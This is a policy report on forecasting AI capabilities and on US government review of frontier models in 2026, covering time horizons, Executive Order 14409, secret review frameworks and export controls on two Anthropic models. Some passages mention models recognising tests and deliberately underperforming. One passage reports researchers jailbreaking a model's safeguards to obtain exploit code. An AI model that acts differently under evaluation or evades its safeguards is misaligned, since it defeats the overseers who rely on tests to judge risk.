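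The 87% that Meserole quoted was the higher of two forecasts. It was based on the best published results, which often came from a harness built for that test. With the researchers' own simple harness, the forecast for January 2026 was 54%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple harness and 62% in the best public one. The better harness therefore raised that model's score by about as much as the researchers expected from a whole year of progress.

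Pimpale and colleagues acknowledged that they had few frontier models to learn from and that some of their checks covered only two months. Most of their data also came from before developers trained models to reason at length, so they warned that progress might be faster than they predicted. Their forecast for when AI would match human experts on a test of AI research skill ranged from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide a range for an official to plan much around.

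### What fourteen months are worth to a government

UK AISI measures a model's hacking ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with 80% reliability, based on estimates of how long each task would take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and the institute could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

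The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* concluded that hacking ability was growing "faster than anyone expected", which is nearly the opposite of Meserole's testimony. Meserole was right about the direction, but the speed surprised people, including a government institute responsible for measuring it.

Small changes in a doubling time make a large difference to a plan. Suppose that models can reliably do one-hour hacking tasks and a government wants to be ready for twenty-hour ones. Doubling one hour 4.3 times gives about twenty hours, so the wait is:

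4.3 × 8 months ≈ 34 months

4.3 × 4.7 months ≈ 20 months

If the government planned with the eight-month figure, it might allow 12 months to get the money, 6 to hire staff, 2 to write standards and 14 for water utilities to replace old equipment. At the faster rate, the twenty-hour models would arrive just as the standards were finished, leaving no time to replace the equipment, which is the only stage that makes a water utility safer. Officials relying on the slower trend would at that point expect models that could manage tasks of only about six hours.

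The institute does not present its trend as a prediction. It timed human experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. But the 4.7-month figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, so no one model explains the drop from eight months.

### METR's time horizons

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, uses the same kind of measure for software work, usually with a reliability of 50%. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, and METR's data suggested that it had doubled every seven months since 2019. At that rate, models would have reached 27 hours in about December 2027. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models already had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that the horizon was doubling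 about every 3.6 months.

Part of this difference may come from harder tasks that METR had added in the meantime. An earlier revision of the task set in January (METR, 2026) shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, because the new tasks lowered METR's estimates for some older models and raised those for some recent ones. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours.

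*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, found the trend fairly solid and the individual horizons less so. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, but errors in the times recorded for humans to complete the tasks could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. A government can tolerate an error of that size, because it equals 1.2 doublings, or about four months at METR's latest rate. An error in the doubling time does more harm because it grows the further ahead a government plans.

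The doublings may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, the doublings were closer in difficulty, so the example of one hour to twenty is reasonably sound if hacking tasks behave like software tasks.

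### From a score to a consequence

Test scores are the easiest thing to forecast about AI because the test stays the same, scores from past models provide data, and the forecaster does not have to predict how people will act.

An ability is harder to forecast than a test score, because a test contains only a sample of the work. Mythos Preview's software score was only slightly above the trend, but the model was far better than its predecessor at turning Firefox flaws into working attacks. Steady progress can produce such a jump when an attack takes many steps. If an attack takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes about 3% of attacks. If its success rate on each step rises to 95%, it completes about 60%, though a forecaster who looked only at single steps would see a moderate improvement.

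Test scores can exaggerate ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so developers can train models on huge numbers of attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, though the newest models had come closer to an acceptable standard than those of a year before.

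In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared the METR trend with data that OpenAI and Google had published on how AI performs in their own staff's work. At 80% reliability, the task lengths he derived from the trend were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because he had to convert between several measures. But OpenAI itself reported that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which were easier to check.

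Forecasting how people will use AI requires knowing what they want to do and what else they need to do it. Meserole testified that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents in their hacking, and that fairly unskilled criminals had sold ransomware written with AI. Another attacker made malicious software that requested harmful code from a commercial model while running. Trends in test scores would not have suggested that use. In biology, by contrast, forecasters expected too much of AI. Before the laboratory trial with 153 novices, both the researchers and outside forecasters greatly overestimated how many people would finish the core tasks with AI's help. The models' high scores on written tests were a poor guide to what beginners could do with them.

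Consequences are the hardest to forecast because they also depend on how other people react. How much damage a model's hacking ability does, for example, depends on whether companies repair their software in time. Even good knowledge of a model may not help, as investors found when Nvidia suddenly lost a large part of its value because of work DeepSeek had published. Forecasts of consequences can also be wrong about whether anything happens at all, which is a more serious error than missing a test score by ten points.

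### Forecasters who changed their dates

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, published her predictions for 2026 on 14 January. She expected the best time horizon on METR's software tasks to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The best model's time horizon was then about five hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. That led Cotra to write in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), that her forecast already felt much too conservative. Her forecast looks better now, since METR reported 27 hours in November, although the tasks had changed.

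The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has made bolder predictions and has publicly graded them. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and quickly becoming far more capable than people. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A later update raised the estimate to about 75%.

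The group's expected dates then moved several times within a year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's middle estimate for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a developer would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. They also admitted that nobody knew which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any would.

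Less than three months later they made a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029.

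Their main reason was a report on Anthropic. METR had estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that size by November at less than 4%.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. So a very large change in a public forecast came from information inside one company. A government without similar access would have to choose between trusting METR's judgment and ignoring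 it, and could not know whether other developers had sped up as much.

### Why tests give limited warning

Tests stop being informative when models get too good at them. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a good model and an extremely good one both score 100%, just as two bad models both score 0%. A test can distinguish models only while their scores fall between these extremes, and models now pass through that range quickly.

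The longest task in UK AISI's collection would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the institute could tell that the model had beaten the trend but not by how much.

Harder tests take more time and money, because someone has to write the tasks and pay experts to try them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that *GPQA*, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024. It also says that Anthropic ended up asking its own researchers whether Claude could do the job of an entry-level colleague, and they said no. The views of staff who use a model every day are useful, but a government can hardly base a rule on the opinion of the company's employees.

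Weak testing can also miss an ability that a model already has. When UK AISI measures time horizons, it limits a model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, but it allows up to 100 million in tests on its simulated networks. Results also depend on the tools a model is given. The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview did worse without access to a running system than without the source code, even when the flaw was purely in the code, so a tester who supplied only the code would have underrated the model.

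A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did, so a good result on a safety test might not hold in real use. A model that deliberately held back would also score too low on a test of its abilities. Testers can make their tests more realistic or examine what happens inside the model, but they cannot rely on the model's own account of whether it was trying.

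These problems mostly lead testers to underestimate danger, so a worrying result deserves more trust than a reassuring one. Several developers already act on this principle. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards to models in 2025 because those models contained information about dangerous weapons. The companies could not prove that the models would help someone build such a weapon, but they could not rule it out either.

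### Organising for surprise

Scenario exercises can be useful even if the scenario never happens. Officials might spend a day acting out a private warning from a developer whose new model can break into every major browser. An exercise like that in early 2026 could have revealed that CISA had no arrangement for getting access to the model, and that nobody had decided what to tell the banks. Exercises are cheap, but participants can practise only for events the organisers have imagined. The organisers also have to choose how fast AI advances in the scenario. *AI 2027* is an unusually detailed scenario by people who follow the field closely, but its measurable predictions for 2025 were too fast by about a third.

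A public research team could look for threats that nobody has put in a scenario. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) argue that governments need their own ability to evaluate the worst risks. Their group, which includes former Google head Eric Schmidt, warns that when technology has sped up, "those most surprised were the pioneers at the frontier". The inventors of the computer, for instance, thought it would have very limited uses.

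Companies mainly test their own products. Zelikow and colleagues want governments also to study what a hostile state might build with models or methods unlike anything in the private sector. Government researchers could use intelligence that companies cannot see, and the people who understand a threat are usually the best at designing a defence. Vaccine researchers already work with dangerous germs for this reason. The group takes no position on how soon AI might surpass people, so its plan does not depend on a particular date.

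The main objection is that a team that looks for new weapons may find them, and someone could then steal or leak the results. The team would also need access to the best models, so the government would still depend on developers' cooperation. Both problems seem manageable, because governments have long experience of keeping weapons research secret and the team could start, as Zelikow and colleagues suggest, with many small experiments on how people might misuse existing models.

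Officials can also watch for classes of threat. Generous and colleagues point out that giving useful warning of a class is often easier than working out how an enemy would create a particular weapon. One of their examples is weather simulation, which uses the same kind of mathematics as much weapons design. An AI system now runs such simulations up to 45,000 times as fast as older methods. An analyst who assumed that gains would come only from computers doubling in speed every 18 months would have expected this in 2045. The analyst could not have known the right date, but could have warned that AI might transform simulation and asked which weapons programmes relied on simulation being slow.

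The results in programming and mathematics suggest another class of problems, those whose answers are easy to check. Hacking belongs to this class because an attacker can tell whether an attack worked. Generous and colleagues would add code-breaking, the design of some explosives and new ways to detect submarines. A navy could start testing now whether its submarines would survive a better detection method, without having to predict when AI would find one.

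A water utility can't use a warning about a whole class of risks to decide which pump controller to replace, and officials may stop listening if they hear the same warning every year. Such warnings work better when a government agrees in advance what will trigger a response. For example, it could decide to brief essential services and release emergency money if its estimate of the doubling time for AI hacking ability falls below six months. UK AISI's February estimate would have met that condition two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But the estimate was internal, and the institute described it publicly only after both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded the trend.

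## Government testing before release: from Executive Order 14110 to 14409

For almost fifteen months, the US government could legally require companies to report a powerful AI model before it existed. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 could have performed that many operations in about 40 hours.

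A company above either threshold had to report how it protected the model from theft, who held the parameters, and what happened when testers tried to make the model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. Biden had no new law to rely on, so he used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Opponents argued that Congress had written it to deal with shortages of weapons and materials, not to supervise software. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

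The reporting scheme ended before anyone could learn much about how well it worked. By outside estimates, GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023, used about a fifth of the computing that would have triggered a report. The order also gave officials no power to test a model themselves or delay its release. But it applied to training, so a company would have had to report a large model even if it never meant to sell it.

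### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department also had a voluntary testing arrangement, which outlasted the order. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the department's AI Safety Institute test their models. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, quotes the agreements as giving NIST access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The briefing also notes that the agreements did not require anyone to publish the results and did not include every frontier developer.

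Claude Mythos Preview made this arrangement look weak. After Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". According to Just Security, an American website on law and security, Trump withdrew a draft order in May, hours before he was due to sign it, because of concerns that it would slow American companies in the race with China. The draft reportedly gave the government up to 90 days with a new model. On 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which allows up to 30 days.

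### How Executive Order 14409 works

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to decide how good a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others.

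This trigger is based on what a model can do, so a developer cannot avoid it by training with less compute. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls it a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's order. The drawback is that it applies later, because a company can estimate its training compute months in advance, but the NSA cannot test a model until it exists.

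The order then sets out voluntary steps for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and it can work with officials to choose those partners. These organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early so that they can repair their systems. The 30 days come before the partners' access, so the public may have to wait considerably longer.

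Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic had largely decided who would get Mythos Preview first. The order gives officials a part in that choice. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Glasswing's first round mostly left out these organisations.

The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse, again voluntary, with AI companies and infrastructure operators to handle the flaws that such models find. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep organisations from scanning the same software, confirm reported flaws, and decide which to repair first. The White House (2026) announced it in July as Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, with support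 from the Pentagon and CISA.

Gold Eagle addresses a real need, because Glasswing's members were finding flaws faster than anyone could check and fix them. But it still has to persuade companies to take part. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog about banking, noted at the launch that nobody had explained how to join or how the clearinghouse would protect the information it collected. A central collection of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to any foreign intelligence service, a risk the Congressional Research Service raises. It adds that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its next budget.

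Finally, the order includes a clause stating that its section on frontier models does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing these models.

Three days later Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11), on the government's own use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs security agencies to make the best models "broadly available" to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. It also directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help companies protect their data centres and models. The two documents are somewhat at odds, because the NSA has to judge which models are dangerously good at hacking while it and its sister agencies are under instructions to acquire the best ones.

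### Is the review really voluntary?

OpenAI went through a version of the review before the government had finished writing the rules. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said OpenAI had planned a general release but changed its plans at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch.

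The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had little choice. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had put export controls on two Anthropic models, which led Anthropic to withdraw them from all its customers. Other developers could see what might happen if they refused a request. The center, a liberal think tank and firm opponent of the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects to a president deciding alone, in secret and without a law from Congress. It gives the hypothetical example of one political party getting early access to a new model before an election while the other does not.

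Just Security published the opposite view soon after the order appeared. It argued that a compulsory permit would need either an existing law, which the order does not invoke, or a new one, and that courts would quickly block a permit requirement that had neither. That is a good answer to the claim that the order itself created a licence, but a weaker one to what happened in June, because a company that agrees to a request has nothing to challenge in court. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate, so its case does not prove coercion. But a company that expects to need the government's goodwill for its next model will find a request hard to refuse.

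### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official told CBS News that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026) wrote the same day, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that the government had classified the benchmark and the thresholds. The framework itself was unclassified, but the White House would not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

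Protect Democracy, an advocacy group critical of the administration, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, gives the group's argument that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, with no oversight from Congress or the public. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that more than two dozen organisations from both sides of politics had signed a letter asking the White House to publish the text.

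The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government had reached an agreement with the group in September but then declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter of 30 October in which it refused. Officials had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page:

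- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, and the confidentiality of internal deliberations.
- A draft of the executive order from 24 May is the only record that the government cited on the legal basis for the programme. It includes discussion with government lawyers, so officials claimed legal privilege as well.
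- The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release. The government said that the names came from confidential customer lists.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. If the tasks were public, developers could train a model to score just under the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service would learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA and perhaps which it cannot stop. The names of trusted partners are sensitive too, since a thief could use them to find a powerful model outside its developer's offices. Companies might also stop handing over customer lists if a lawsuit could make the lists public.

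These reasons apply much less well to a description of the procedure. The president published its outline in June, and at least three companies have read a draft. Officials could black out any passage that reveals the tests, but according to the letter, they cannot separate out anything fit for release. The national-security exemption also covers only classified information, and in August the White House was treating the framework as unclassified. It may have classified the framework later, or the August description may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims in the documents it reviewed.

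Secrecy creates practical problems for the review. A developer that has not seen the framework cannot plan a release around it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview that the biggest companies received. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, UK AISI might lose the early access that let it test Mythos Preview before launch, and the United States would lose a useful second opinion.

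### A narrow test and a short window

According to the Congressional Research Service, a dangerous model could get past the review if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. The agency adds that a developer might hesitate to take part because officials may ask probing questions about how it built the model and what data it used.

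The administration can reply that it could set up a voluntary scheme in two months, whereas Congress might have taken years to pass a mandatory one. Developers also get benefits such as help with security and early warning of what officials will object to. This reply is reasonable for the few large American companies that already deal with Washington. It does not address companies that see the review as a delay, or foreign developers, whom no American scheme would bind, whether voluntary or mandatory.

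The benchmark covers only hacking, which is harder to defend. Anthropic already treats its newer models as capable of helping someone make a known chemical or biological weapon. A hacking test may still identify many such models, since models that are good at hacking tend to be good at programming and reasoning too. But it would miss a specialised model that designs proteins and cannot write code. Biden's order had a separate threshold for that kind of model, and Trump's has no equivalent.

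Thirty days may be enough to run a prepared set of tests, but perhaps not to discover an ability that no one expected. Mythos Preview's scores, for example, were still rising when UK AISI's tests stopped. A tester who needs to write new tasks and hire experts to try them will probably still be working when the thirty days end.

### One agency that sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order leaves too much to the NSA's director, who both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Because the tests are secret, outside experts cannot catch mistakes. If the benchmark's tasks were too easy, for example, the NSA might review ordinary models unnecessarily, and the developers could not show what had gone wrong.

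The federation wants the Pentagon to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already do secret work for the government, and restrictions on their other work keep them from depending on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, so a utility or software maker could tell whether it might qualify.

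An extra assessor would take time and money, but the federation considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. A more serious limitation is that the centres depend for much of their work on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be independent of the developers but only partly independent of the agency they were checking. Even so, letting a second group of specialists see the benchmark would be a real improvement. Publishing criteria for partners would be easier, because it would reveal nothing about the tests.

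The case for the present arrangement is that the NSA knows more about hacking than any other part of the government, and that the order already requires its director to consult several other officials. Consultation is a weak check, though, if those officials lack the expertise to disagree. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it may want to keep using a flaw that a bank would want repaired. That is another reason to involve someone outside the agency.

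### Models that stay inside the company

The review begins when a developer plans to share a model with outsiders. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* argues that this is too late. The institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, supports the administration's policy but wants it to cover models that developers are still using only internally. It estimates that these were about two months ahead of public models in early 2026. OpenAI, for example, announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. Developers need some of that time to add safeguards and make the model cheaper to run, but their staff can use it in the meantime, including to build the next model.

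The order does let a developer ask about models "under development", but the institute considers it unclear whether this would give officials access to such a model, or at what stage. A company that never releases anything has no reason to ask. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model, and the institute says the government has no visibility into its work.

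The institute worries most about theft. A foreign government that stole an internal model the US government had never seen could attack with better tools than American defenders had. The institute also fears misuse by employees, especially Chinese nationals, who it says make up "perhaps as much as 50%" of researchers at the top companies. That figure is very loose, and nationality is poor evidence of intent. But insiders are a risk whatever their nationality, since anyone with access to an unrestricted model could misuse it.

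The institute offers three options for closing the gap. First, the government could interpret the existing framework to include internal models, so that a developer would give officials access as soon as a model matched or beat the company's best on the classified benchmark. This needs no new order and could start at once, but companies could still refuse. It might also overwhelm the NSA, because developers train new versions constantly and even a slight improvement would require access. Setting a minimum improvement would solve that problem, though a developer could then make several smaller improvements without reporting any of them.

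Alternatively, the president could require access. This would cover companies that refuse to volunteer, and it would let the NSA and the Treasury use a new model for defence before anyone else had it. But it would have greater drawbacks than the other options in almost every way. The government would need a legal basis, and an old law that lets it collect information may not let it demand the use of a company's most valuable product. More people would have access to models that thieves want to steal. Developers might also delay telling officials about a model while their lawyers argued over whether it met the definition.

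The mildest option is a regular report, perhaps monthly, on what a company's best internal models can do, how much computing power it devotes to them and where their security is weak. The institute acknowledges that officials would know about a model without being able to use it to strengthen defences. They would also have to trust the company's own tests. But reports take few resources, put no extra copies of a model at risk and would help the government decide when to ask for more. They would also bring back much of what Biden's order required, but based on a model's abilities instead of computing power.

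Reports are the best place to start, and Congress should make them compulsory, because voluntary reports cannot close a gap caused by companies that stay silent. The government could then ask for access to the few models that the reports show to be well beyond any it has seen.

### CAISI's money and standing

Executive Order 14409 does not mention CAISI and gives its parent, NIST, only a right to be consulted. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts this at about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which would therefore be between $80 million and $90 million. The United States has most of the leading developers and a much larger economy, so it could afford to match that budget.

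Comparing the two budgets understates what Washington spends on testing AI, because the NSA tests in secret with money from elsewhere. But CAISI was the part of the government that published results for companies, foreign officials and other researchers to use and criticise. In June a House committee voted unanimously to establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. Congress would still have to provide the money, because authorisation only permits spending.

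CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. The administration hired one in April and fired him within days. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that his successor, Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, temporarily in charge. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its evaluations. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

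Critics fear that the White House will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. Both could happen, and a center with more money and no freedom to publish would be useful to the president but not to a hospital deciding how much to worry about a new model.

### Awareness, quick policy and incident response

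In November 2025, five months before Mythos Preview, CNAS proposed that the government build three capacities: awareness of what AI can do, the ability to change policy quickly, and readiness to respond when something goes wrong. It argued that these would let the government avoid both broad regulation and waiting for proof. Waiting is risky because defences take time to build and because one disaster could turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power.

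To keep the government aware of AI risks, CNAS wanted CAISI to lead work on them across all agencies. It also wanted the White House science office to plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary measures failed. Trump's order gave the lead to the NSA and the Treasury and includes no such fallback. The NSA may well be better than CAISI at judging hacking tools, but it is an odd choice to watch for risks in biology or finance, and it rarely publishes its findings.

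The government has done better on speed. It issued a new order eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement and had a finished framework in under four months. That was barely fast enough, as Z.ai was preparing to publish the parameters of GLM-5.3 that same August. CNAS wanted officials to write plans for likely emergencies and report regularly to Congress. Both would have helped in June, when the government had to decide what to do about GPT-5.6 without finished rules. If no one outside the White House has seen such plans, it is hard to tell whether a quick decision is arbitrary.

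Incident response has received the least attention. CNAS recommended joint exercises with AI companies, updates to CISA's response plans, a formal review after each serious incident, and talks with other countries, including adversaries, about incidents. Gold Eagle covers only one part of incident response, repairing software flaws. The order does not require developers to report incidents in which their models cause harm, and it names no agency to take charge if a developer reports one.

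The CNAS plan is sensible, but it depends heavily on its first part, because officials can't adjust policy to a model or rehearse for an ability that they don't know exists. Anthropic's early warning about Mythos Preview was useful, but one company's conduct is a weak basis for a national warning system. The fallback plan for compulsory sharing is therefore the most valuable item on the CNAS list, and officials should write it while the voluntary system still seems to be working.

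## Eighteen days of export controls on two Anthropic models

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5's filters passed likely hacking requests to an older model, and only a few members of Project Glasswing got access to Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using either model, and within hours Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

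The government had examined Fable 5 before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), US officials, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

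### From a warning to a worldwide shutdown

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of the safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and belongs to Project Glasswing, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

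Amazon alerted the government, according to a person close to the White House cited in Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Officials contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June. According to David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A source told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic considered the jailbreak simple and easy to achieve with other models. One official said, "Export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours", according to a Politico account cited in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

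Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. He ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also applied to foreigners in the United States, such as a French engineer on a work visa in Chicago. The company therefore cut off everyone's access to both models, though its older models stayed available.

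Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. This meant that the version with fewer safeguards came back first, but officials knew who would be using it. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

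### How using a model became an export

Export controls normally start with a published rule or list that sets out which goods need a licence and applies to every company. Lutnick used a quicker method, an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick's letter was the first known use of export controls on access to a particular frontier model.

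The letter applied to people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. If an American engineer shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in Texas, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's home country, since the colleague could take the knowledge there. Citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign. The rule is meant for the release of technology or source code (a program's human-readable instructions).

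Asking a model a question probably does not fit this description. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that a user of Fable never sees its parameters, design or source code. The department could answer that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to a release. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

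The department's past advice also counts against it. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three published opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

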